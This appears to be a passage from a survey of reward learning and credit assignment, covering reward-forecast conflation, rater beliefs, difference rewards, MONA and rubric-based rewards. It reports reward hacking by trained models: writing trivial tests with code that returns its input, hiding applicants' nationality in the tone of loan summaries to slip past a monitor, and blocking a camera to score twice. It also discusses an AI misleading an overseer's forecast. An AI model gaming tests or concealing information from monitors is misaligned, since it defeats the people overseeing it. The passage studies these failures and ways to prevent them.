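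Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward model wrongly counts this kind of forecast as reward. Their three-state example can be told as a story about a prospector. Each day of searching costs nothing and has a 1% chance of turning up a promising site. A day of digging there costs 1, and the next day brings gold worth 20, after which the search starts again. A full cycle takes 102 days on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a day. The prospector could also keep digging without ever finishing the hole, which loses 1 every day and is the worst possible result.

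A rater who watches one day of digging at a promising site knows that gold is close, and approves. Suppose the reward model therefore gives that day +1 instead of −1 and scores all other days correctly. Finishing each hole now earns 21 per cycle, or about 0.21 a day, while digging forever earns 1 a day, so a system that maximises this reward never reaches the gold.

The mistaken score of 1 is a twentieth of the gold's value, the same fraction Marklund and colleagues use. It causes harm here only if the search takes more than 19 days on average. If the search is shorter, a full cycle earns more than 1 a day even under the mistaken scores, so finishing the hole is still the best policy.

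Their general definition uses the optimal long-run value $V_*(s)$, which is the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that an optimal policy expects to collect from state $s$ onwards. A learned reward $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with this value if, apart from its scale and a constant,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*,$$

where $\beta$, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. If a day of searching has a long-run value of 0, a day of digging has a value of 18.6 and a day of gold 19.8. Digging is nearly as valuable as gold because gold follows it the next day. Digging forever becomes the best policy under $\hat r$ once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.06. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, maximising $\hat r$ produces the worst possible policy if the prize is large enough and the opportunity rare enough.

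Ordinary reward learning can result in $\beta = 1$. Suppose raters compare pairs of single steps from the same state, and judge each step by its own reward plus the later rewards they expect. If a developer fits a model that assumes raters count only the step's own reward, then with unlimited data that connect all the states, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant. With a 1% chance of finding a site, the prospector then digs forever whenever the gold is worth more than about 1.01.

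Marklund and colleagues expect problems when the real goal is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in 2018, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. Therapists first ask such patients to resist the urge for perhaps a minute, then for longer. A reward model fitted to therapists' choices may give a high score to each short success. Since a cured patient leaves, the AI therapist could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues caution that real learned rewards are unlikely to match their formula exactly.

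The danger comes from adding up scores across steps. If training ignores everything after the step a system is taking, a score that includes the rater's forecast is the right thing for the system to maximise. Some designers deliberately use an overseer's foresight in this way.

### Separating the goal from the forecast

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume that raters judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. This score is again an advantage, but relative to an optimal policy instead of the learner's current one. For the prospector, every optimal decision scores 0 and each day of needless digging scores about −1.19, which is the loss of 1 plus the 0.19 that an average day would have earned. Adding up these scores does no harm if they are exact, because the highest possible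 total is 0 and only optimal decisions achieve it.

Learned scores are never exact, though. Suppose a robot has to reach a door, which ends the task, and every step has a reward of −1. A step towards the door then has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. If all the learned scores are 1.1 too high, a step away followed by a step back scores −0.9 + 1.1 = 0.2, and the robot can keep adding to its total by repeating these two steps forever instead of going through the door. Comparisons between paths of equal length can't reveal the error, because the error adds the same amount to both paths.

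The error disappears if the robot takes the highest-scoring action at each step without adding up future scores. Knox and colleagues prefer this method. They argue that chatbot developers already use it in effect, because they train on each response's score as if nothing came after it.

Interpreting choices as advantages still assumes that the rater understands the environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a rater who prefers that a robot step left because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to a treasure. A system that knows the left edge is a dead end and assumes the rater knows it too would conclude that the rater likes the left edge for its own sake. The paper compares three ways to score a path of $T$ steps.

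| Score | Formula | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t<T} r(s_t,a_t)$ | The learned reward includes the rater's forecasts |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_{t<T} A_*(s_t,a_t)$ | The learned reward includes the rater's mistakes about the world |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_{t<T} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$ | Some comparisons can't separate $r$ from $V$ |

The third score adds $V(s_T)$, the rater's estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow from the final state. The developer fits $r$ and $V$ together, then trains the system on $r$ alone. In the grid example, the rater's mistaken belief ends up in $V$.

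Human choices can separate the reward for a behaviour from $V$, the value of the expected future, only if the comparisons are suitable. Suppose a rater compares a prospector standing at a site with one who has dug for an extra day and is still there. Both have the same expected future, so $V$ cancels, and a preference for the first shows that the extra day is bad in itself. If the rater compares only single steps from the same state, and rewards depend only on the state, the reward cancels instead and the choices reveal only $V$.

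Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a pair of functions $r$ and $V$ reproduces all of a rater's choices between paths, $r$ expresses the rater's goals even if the rater's forecasts are wrong. The proof assumes that some reward can express those goals, that the rater chooses between paths by imagining how each would continue, and that the rater believes a path's effect on the future eventually fades. The prospector meets these conditions, but they don't hold when a choice permanently locks the system into a different future.

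### What raters believe about the system's abilities

To forecast what will follow, a rater also has to guess how well the system will perform. A cliff road may be quicker than an inland road, but only a reliable driver should take it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, point out that if raters assume perfect driving and prefer clips of the cliff road, a car trained on their ratings may drive off the edge. In their theory, the ideal rater has an accurate idea of the best policy that training on the ratings could produce.

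An experiment tested this with simulated raters and a robot on a grid with cliffs. When half of the robot's moves were random, raters who knew this produced policies with an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who assumed no moves were random. But when a tenth of its moves were random, raters who assumed none were random did better, with an average return of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for raters who knew the true rate. Raters with accurate beliefs produced the highest return at three of the four rates tested.

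Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Those who saw the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who saw safe driving (p = 0.015). But the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the no-video group. Each group had only 46 people, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

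Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of what the system currently does. This makes the raters' assumptions more accurate, but the ratings then reflect the system at that stage of training and may need replacing as it improves.

### What raters believe they have seen

Raters can also be wrong about what the system did, as with the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. In other cases, the rater knows something that isn't in the reward model's input. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives the example of a user's beliefs, goals and mood, which affect how good a reply is but can't be observed directly by a system. The paper's method gives the reward model an estimate of this hidden state, based on the whole history instead of only the latest observation.

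Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating each rating as a judgement of what the rater believed had happened. Suppose someone rating computer programs cares about two features, whether a program works (worth $w$) and whether it has a security hole (worth $h$). Programs A and B both work, and the rater gives each a 5 without noticing that A has a security hole. Program C also works, but the rater notices its security hole and gives it −3.

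A developer who fits the ratings to the programs' actual features by least squares gets $w=5$ and $h=-4$. A working program with a hole then scores 1, so training would still reward it. If the developer knows that the rater missed the hole in A, then A's rating reflects only $w$, so $w=5$. The rating of C implies that $w+h=-3$, so $h=-8$. A is therefore worth −3 to the rater, even though they rated it 5.

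In general, let $\lambda_\omega$ be the strength of feature $\omega$ in a trajectory, $\epsilon_\omega$ the strength that the rater believes it has, and $R_\omega$ how much the rater cares about it. The true return is $\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega$, while the rating is $\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega$. The true returns remain partly uncertain if some change to the weights $R_\omega$ would alter a true return without altering any rating. Without program C, for example, $h$ could be any number, including a positive one. Lang and Forré prove that this uncertainty disappears if the feature strengths of every possible trajectory are a weighted combination of feature strengths that the rater has believed were present. The rater can therefore miss many security holes, but has to notice some.

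Prior knowledge can reduce the number of ratings needed. In another of their examples, the designer learns how much a child likes rule-breaking, unusual storytelling, scariness and moral lessons from her ratings of four stories. If the designer already knows that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three ratings are enough.

The method has the same limits as additive scores. If the value of one feature depends on another, the list of features has to include their combination. The developer also has to know what raters believe, which may be no easier than knowing what they value. Lang and Forré acknowledge that a model with a single feature called "goodness" always fits, but to use it, the developer would already have to know how good each trajectory is.

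Lang and Forré show that the developer can use a substitute for the true belief model if it can represent the same true returns and ratings and leaves no uncertainty of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a capable AI model. To imitate what raters understand, a developer could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They call these ideas preliminary and report no experiments.

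### Judging one option and judging two

A rater who sees only one behaviour also has to imagine the alternatives. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 on average for the smaller and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, while anyone can recognise a torn cover as a defect.

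Similarly, a rater who sees one summary of a contract will notice a spelling mistake but may not notice that the summary leaves out half the exceptions until a second summary lists them. But comparisons can also draw attention to differences that don't matter to a user who will see only one response.

AI judges seem easier to mislead when they compare responses directly than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues added features that sway language-model judges but don't improve a response. This reversed about 35% of the judges' direct comparisons, but only 9% of their verdicts based on separate scores. Being more robust to this kind of manipulation doesn't make separate scores better at revealing an omission.

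A Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, regardless of what the rater saw beside it. If a developer combined the answers from people who saw one dictionary with those from people who saw two, no pair of scores could reproduce both rankings, and the fitted order would depend on the size of each group.

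## Assessing one component with the others held fixed

Ratings of single behaviours depend on what the raters assume about everything else. In many tasks, the dependable score is for the whole, such as a firm's profit or a football team's result, and it is hard to work out what each part contributed. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, describes this problem in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. In his account, someone pursues a task with a strategy made of interacting pieces and wants to use feedback on how well they are doing to improve the strategy.

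Demski describes an early attempt that went wrong. In the 1970s John Holland began work on learning systems made of small rules that exchanged money. A rule that produced a good output earned money and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it, and so on down the chain. Some rules became parasites, which earned money by activating useful rules but contributed nothing themselves. Other researchers stopped crediting single rules and instead kept or discarded whole sets of rules.

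Backpropagation solves part of the problem for neural networks by calculating how a small change to each weight would alter the overall error if the other weights stayed fixed. But it needs an error to start from. A system that predicts tomorrow's temperature will learn the right answer tomorrow, but a system that acts learns only how its chosen action turned out, not how the alternatives would have. Demski argues that learning to act therefore depends on some estimate of what else could have happened. That estimate can come from a simulator, a learned model or a person.

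### Marginal contributions

The *marginal contribution* of a component is the value of the whole with that component minus the value of the whole with the component removed or replaced by a default. The engineer's machine from the earlier example was worth 6 with inch bolts and nuts, 2 with only the bolts changed to metric, 3 with only the nuts changed, and 10 with both changed. Each change therefore has two marginal contributions, depending on whether the other change has been made.

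| How to credit each change | Metric bolts | Metric nuts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it alone, starting from the inch machine | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| Undo it alone, starting from the metric machine | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Average over both orders | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The two changes together raise the machine's value by 4. Their contributions in the second row add up to 15 because each includes the whole interaction of 11, and subtracting it once gives 4. With redundant parts, the sum of the contributions is too low instead. If either of two smoke alarms would wake the household, removing one makes no difference, so each has a marginal contribution of zero, although removing both would put the family in danger.

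The third row gives the *Shapley values*, an average that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. With more components, each one's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the components could be added. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, and they give the two smoke alarms half the credit each. Calculating them exactly can require the value of every combination, or 1,024 values for ten on-off components.

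Shapley values divide credit fairly, but they can be a poor guide to what to change next. For the engineer's machine, they equal the least-squares scores found earlier, which are higher for metric bolts than for inch bolts even while the nuts are inch. Marginal contributions in the present machine correctly show that changing the bolts alone would not help. They also show that changing the nuts alone would not help, so a series of single-part improvements never leads to the metric machine.

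### Difference rewards

Researchers who train teams of learning systems face the same problem, because every agent in the team affects a shared reward. A *difference reward* gives each agent its own marginal contribution:

$$D^a=r(s,\mathbf{u})-r\bigl(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},c^a)\bigr).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $\mathbf{u}$ the list of all the agents' actions, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ the actions of everyone except agent $a$, and $c^a$ a default action for agent $a$. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $a$ does. So if the other agents don't change their actions, any change in agent $a$'s action that raises its difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount.

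Difference rewards can account for crowding. In the beach example, a chatbot recommended either a public beach, always worth 6 to each visitor, or a quiet one, worth $10-8p$ to each visitor when a share $p$ of users went there. If the default is the public beach, sending one more person to the quiet beach earns a difference reward of about $(10-16p)-6$. This reward falls to zero at $p=\tfrac14$, the share that was best for users overall. The second term of the difference reward makes the correction that earlier needed a separate calculation.

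Giving every agent the team's whole reward would create the same incentives, but with much more noise. If a hundred agents act at once, a good choice by one can coincide with bad luck for the other ninety-nine. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that subtracting the reward the team would have received with one agent's action replaced removes some of this noise, so the effect of that agent's choice is easier to detect. The subtraction can also reduce communication. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that rewarding each router for the network's total throughput means sending that total to every router at every step.

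The same paper uses the name "wonderful life utility" for a difference reward that compares the world with one in which the agent had, loosely, never existed. The default used for comparison changes the size of the credit. With metric nuts in place, metric bolts earn 7 if the default is inch bolts, but 10 if the default is no bolts and a machine without bolts is worth nothing. Metric bolts beat inch bolts by 7 in both cases, so the default doesn't change which action is best. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes an alternative, the "aristocrat utility", which compares an agent's action with its average action instead of a fixed default.

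All of these rewards protect the team only against changes by one agent at a time. Suppose one agent chooses the bolts and another the nuts, and both currently choose inch. Neither can gain by switching alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium, so both stay put even though they would gain 4 by switching together. Under a difference reward, the team's best outcome is always a Nash equilibrium, but worse outcomes can be equilibria too.

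### Learning the counterfactual

To calculate a difference reward, one has to know what the team would have earned if one agent had acted differently. A simulator can replay the situation, but the real world can't. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replace the simulator with a critic, a network that learns to predict the team's return from the situation and all the agents' actions. Their method, COMA, scores agent $a$'s action by

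$$Q(s,\mathbf{u})-\sum_{v}\pi^a(v\mid h)\,Q\bigl(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},v)\bigr),$$

where $Q$ is the critic's prediction, $h$ is what the agent has seen and done so far, and $\pi^a$ is its policy. The sum averages over every action $v$ that the agent might have taken, while the other agents' actions stay as they were. This removes the need for a default action.

Suppose the agent responsible for bolts picks metric 30% of the time, and the nuts are metric. Its average result is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1. Subtracting this average from each result gives metric bolts a score of 10 − 5.1 = 4.9 and inch bolts 3 − 5.1 = −2.1. If the nuts are inch, the average is 4.8, metric bolts score −2.8 and inch bolts 1.2. The score for the same bolts changes with the nuts, as it should. The critic has access to everything during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

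Whether the two agents find the metric machine depends on where they start. Let $p$ be the probability of metric bolts and $q$ the probability of metric nuts. If the agents choose independently, the expected value of the machine is

$$J(p,q)=6-4p-3q+11pq.$$

Raising $p$ slightly helps if $q$ is above 4/11, and raising $q$ slightly helps if $p$ is above 3/11. Agents that start at 50% on both choices drift towards the metric machine, while agents that start at 10% drift towards the inch machine. Small steps make it safe to treat the two choices separately. Raising both probabilities from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.015 for the bolts, 0.025 for the nuts and only 0.0011 for the interaction. But agents that take small steps can't jump from one good combination to another. Foerster and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, and both matched machines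 are locally optimal in this example.

They tested the method on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent for each unit and a shared reward based mainly on damage. Units could see no further than they could shoot. The table gives the average percentage of battles won. The second column of results is for a version that keeps the central critic but compares each action with the expected return of the situation, instead of with an average over one agent's options.

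| Team | COMA | Central critic, ordinary baseline | Better of two independent-learning methods | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 57 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 27 | 63 |

COMA did best of the learning methods with every team, although its 95% confidence interval overlaps that of the ordinary baseline for every team except the wraiths. Most of the improvement over independent learners came from giving the critic the full state of the game. On the mixed team, COMA did worse than a simple rule of running into range and attacking one enemy at a time. Foerster and colleagues found that the main obstacle to larger teams was exploration by many agents at once, not the size of the critic. That fits the machine example, in which the agents have to try a combination before any critic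 can credit them for it.

### Dividing a value function by reward component

The components can also be parts of the reward. A designer of a simulated moon lander might reward a safe landing and penalise fuel use, so the total reward is $R=\sum_i w_iR_i$, with a weight $w_i$ for each component. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train a critic to predict the future total of each component separately. For any fixed policy $\pi$,

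$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The sum is exact because every term describes the future that $\pi$ produces. It fails if each term describes the policy that would be best for that component alone. Suppose firing the engine earns 100 for landing and loses 30 for fuel, while leaving it off loses 100 for crashing and nothing for fuel. The best landing score and the best fuel score add up to 100, but no policy earns more than 70.

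The designer can change the weights and recalculate the value of the current policy without retraining it. If fuel counts eight times as much, firing the engine is worth 100 − 240 = −140. But the formula doesn't give the value of the policy that training would find under the new weights, since that policy might use less fuel to land. The decomposition also assumes that the reward is a sum. Each component may depend on several features, so a designer who cares about matching threads can include a component for them, but only if they know it is needed.

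Separate predictions help explain why a system behaves badly. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's *influence* by removing it from the total and calculating how much the preferred action changes. Influence is therefore a marginal contribution to behaviour rather than to value. A large component can have little influence if the system receives nearly the same amount of it from every action.

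In one test, a simulated two-legged robot earned reward for moving forward and lost reward for falling. Moving forward had more influence except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it met an obstacle it couldn't pass. At the obstacle, it stood still rather than risk a fall. A designer who saw only the total reward would know that the robot had stopped, but not that the penalty for falling was keeping it there. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest phasing in components that discourage exploration in this way. They also use the method to detect missing information in the state and errors in particular value predictions. As with the smoke alarms, influence can miss the effect of two components that favour the same action, because removing either one may change nothing.

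Their first version performed worse than ordinary training, partly because its estimates were too low. The underlying algorithm uses the lower of two critics' estimates to guard against overestimation, and the first version did this for each component separately. Suppose one critic predicts 5 and 1 for two components, and the other predicts 2 and 3. The lower total is 5, but taking the lower estimate for each component gives 2 + 1 = 3. Using both predictions from the critic with the lower total fixes this. With that change and a method for handling conflicts between components during training, the system slightly outperformed ordinary training on average across eight environments.

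### Scoring the steps of a task

The components of a task can also be its steps. A process reward model scores each step given the earlier ones, so it can account for how the step interacts with them. Its input doesn't include how later steps will use the current one.

That gap matters when training adds up the scores. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that step-level rewards under ordinary reinforcement learning encourage a process that looks good and also leads to high rewards later. A system can then use one innocent-looking step to prepare for another. They define *multi-step reward hacking* as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps that are jointly necessary for that return but individually insufficient.

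Their remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action that maximises the immediate reward plus everything the system expects to earn later. MONA trains each action only on

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to predict this without seeing what actually follows. The system can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer approves each step. This is the case in which, as explained earlier, a score may safely include a rater's forecast, since nothing adds it to later rewards.

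Changing the bolts on the engineer's machine to metric before changing the nuts lowers its value from 6 to 2, a change of −4. An overseer who knows that metric nuts can follow may add 8 for the expected improvement, so the step scores −4 + 8 = 4 and training encourages it. An overseer who has never heard of metric nuts adds nothing, so the step still scores −4 and the system stays with the inch machine. MONA can therefore use an interaction between steps only if the overseer foresees it.

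### What MONA prevented

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial environments, using the same step-level rewards for both methods. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not instructed to check whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Asked for code to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times, with an already sorted list, and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests.

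Suppose thorough tests score 0.10 and the code then passes 60% of them, while trivial tests score 0.08 and the code passes all of them. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the test score, which gives 0.70 for thorough tests and 1.08 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step on the test scores alone, so it favours thorough tests. If both kinds of test scored 0.10, MONA would favour neither.

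Daniel Filan raised this possibility in an interview with David Lindner, a core contributor to MONA. Lindner replied that the rating model probably favoured comprehensive tests slightly, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that people would find ten identical tests odd too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack, but weaker evidence about what happens when the preparation looks exactly as good as honest work.

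In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then approved or rejected it using only the summary. The applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about that. The model given ordinary training scored higher and still almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. When two applicants differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh woman's finances more favourably than the English woman's.

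Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the two steps had adapted to each other. They kept the summaries but had a frozen copy of the original model make the decision. Early in ordinary training, the summaries' tone alone was enough to sway the frozen copy's decisions. Later, the trained model made better use of the hidden information than the frozen copy could, so the hack had come to depend on both steps. The monitor contributed little to the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still concealed it.

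The third environment is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. For MONA, the approval came from the value function of a policy that behaved as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never scored twice and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In a separate test, MONA also removed the hack from a policy that always used it at the start of training.

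### What MONA costs and requires

A system trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise it over the whole task. The loss is harmless when the extra reward would have come from trivial tests, but some surprising plans are good. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably miss such a move, because its overseers would not have approved it. They advise against using MONA for today's systems and propose it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

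MONA provably finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy. But an overseer who could state that approval would already know the value of every position in the task. If the approval instead equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, MONA provably does at least as well as the expert in every situation. This second result is more useful because it shows that MONA can improve on imitation even when nobody knows the best policy.

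Approval that people or models have to learn is harder to get right. Heath replaced the ideal approval on the grid with simple classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best version produced no hacking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The experiment used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run, so it doesn't establish whether the agent would become competent or start hacking with longer training.

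Basing approval on observed results spares the overseer from having to predict them, but it can also reward hacks. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model decide each loan and used the result as approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the tone, since that swayed the frozen model's decisions. When approval depended only on whether a plan seemed sensible, the overseer's ignorance of the hack had helped prevent it, because a secret message earned no extra approval.

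A system might also exploit errors in an overseer's forecast. Filan recounts an objection by the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and the overseer imagines how the book will continue. If the overseer imagines a successful book without noticing that it will be propaganda, they will approve the first paragraph and the whole plan will go ahead. Farquhar and colleagues' analysis does not rule this out. They prove that a MONA system has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it does have an incentive to influence the approval of its present step. They count such deception as single-step hacking and expect it to be easier to detect if the steps are short.

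### Helping people judge the whole

All these methods need someone or something to work out how a part affects the result. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) prefer to have people judge outcomes and let reinforcement learning find the actions that produce them. They argue that scoring individual actions, as with the advantages discussed earlier, requires people to know roughly how to perform the task well, which limits how far the system can surpass them. Developers who use MONA accept that limit to get plans that people understand. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether people can judge outcomes more reliably than steps.

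Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling* for outcomes that nobody can judge unaided. People first train an assistant on a simpler task using their own judgements. That assistant then helps them evaluate a more capable system, which can help them evaluate the next. For example, a person training a system to write a fantasy novel might use assistants, each also trained on human judgements, to summarise the plot, trace the development of the characters and check the grammar. The person then combines their reports into one score for the novel.

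The person doesn't have to add up separate marks, so the method can handle interactions, provided the reports reveal them. Suppose a queen exposes a traitor by reading his letter, although an earlier chapter says she never learned to read. If the plot summary mentions that she read the letter and the character summary mentions her illiteracy, the person can spot the contradiction. If the plot summary says only that she exposes the traitor, the person can't spot it from the reports, even though both are accurate.

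Leike and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They require the subtasks to cover every aspect of the task, because the new system might otherwise push a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. One suggestion is to have one assistant propose a division and another look for what it leaves out. In the queen example, the second assistant would have to ask for a check that plot and character are consistent, not just for another aspect to examine alone. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether mistakes by early assistants grow or shrink as later systems build on them.

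### Feedback on any part

Recursive reward modelling still trains the final system through a score for its outcomes, and two explanations of that score can fit the data equally well. For example, "honest replies are good" and "whatever the trainer will reward is good" predict the same rewards as long as the trainer rewards only honest replies. *Complete feedback* is a proposal to let the trainer give feedback on any part of a system, including the hypotheses it uses to make predictions. The trainer could then reject the second explanation directly, without waiting for a case where the two predict different rewards. The trainer would still have to recognise a bad hypothesis, so access to every part is not enough to make the system safe.

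The result of a correction also depends on what happens to the other parts afterwards. Suppose a trainer changes the inch machine's bolts to metric and leaves the nuts alone, which lowers its value from 6 to 2. If training can still adjust both parts, it might undo the correction by restoring the inch bolts, which gains 4, or it might fit metric nuts, which gains 8. If the trainer can keep the bolts metric, fitting metric nuts is the only improvement left.

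## Splitting the judgement of one response into criteria

A judge can also divide up a response without taking its text apart, by asking a separate question about each quality it should have. Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their two-month-old baby has a temperature of 39 °C. A doctor might want the reply to do five things:

1. tell the parent to get urgent medical care
2. explain how to take a baby's temperature
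3. mention keeping up feeds
4. suggest light clothing
5. list warning signs to watch for

To train a model on rubrics like this one, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, start by having a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, with a reference answer as a guide. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers turn these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Another model then checks each response against each criterion. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

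$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Pitfalls take the form "the response avoids misinformation", so meeting a criterion always adds to the score. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Training then uses GRPO, with 16 responses to each prompt.

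Gunjal and colleagues want criteria that a judge can assess in isolation. That makes judging easier, but the formula again applies the additive model, this time to criteria, rewarding each one as if its value didn't depend on the others.

If the doctor's five criteria have equal weights, a reply that never mentions urgent care but meets the other four criteria scores 0.8. A reply that sends the parent to hospital and meets two of the others scores 0.6. Training therefore favours the first reply, even though it could lead to the baby's death.

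### Choosing better weights

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect this danger before training. Its measure, "failure score retention", is the largest share of the score that a response can keep if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. If all weights are positive, this equals 1 minus the smallest core criterion's share of the total weight. For the doctor's rubric, the retention is 0.8.

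They also compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to have larger weights. However, GPT-5.5 played all five members of each panel, so some of these mismatches may be the panel's mistakes rather than the human experts'.

A larger weight on urgent care can fix the example. The safe reply misses two of the easier criteria, so it scores higher once urgent care counts for more than those two. But in a rubric with thirty criteria, a bad reply could meet many more of the easy ones. To ensure that it never outscores the safe reply this way, the weight on urgent care would have to exceed all the other weights combined.

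*MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts the weights during training instead. It pools criteria of similar severity and role, measures how often the policy fails each group, and shifts weight towards the groups it fails most. The weight of criterion $k$ in group $g$ is

$$w_k=\omega_h\,e^{\tau_g},$$

where $\omega_h$ depends on the criterion's severity and $\tau_g$ is the adjustment for its group. Criteria that the policy has already mastered then take up less of the reward. At any given moment, though, the score is still a sum, and enough minor items can still outweigh a major one.

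### Why training finds the cheap criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains why a policy would make such trades. If the policy meets criterion $j$ with probability $p_j$, its expected reward is $\sum_j w_jp_j/\sum_j w_j$. With five equal weights, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the expected reward. Recognising an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while a reminder about feeds is a stock sentence it can already produce. Both earn the same reward, so maximising it does not favour the harder one. This argument concerns the objective and does not prove what a training algorithm will do.

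The researchers tested the argument before training anything. They took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made small edits to them and recorded how the reward changed. The table compares an ordinary weighted sum with two versions that group the criteria. In the first, a group counts only if all its criteria hold. The second, called ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a clause on what would make the answer fail, such as delaying urgent care.

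| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

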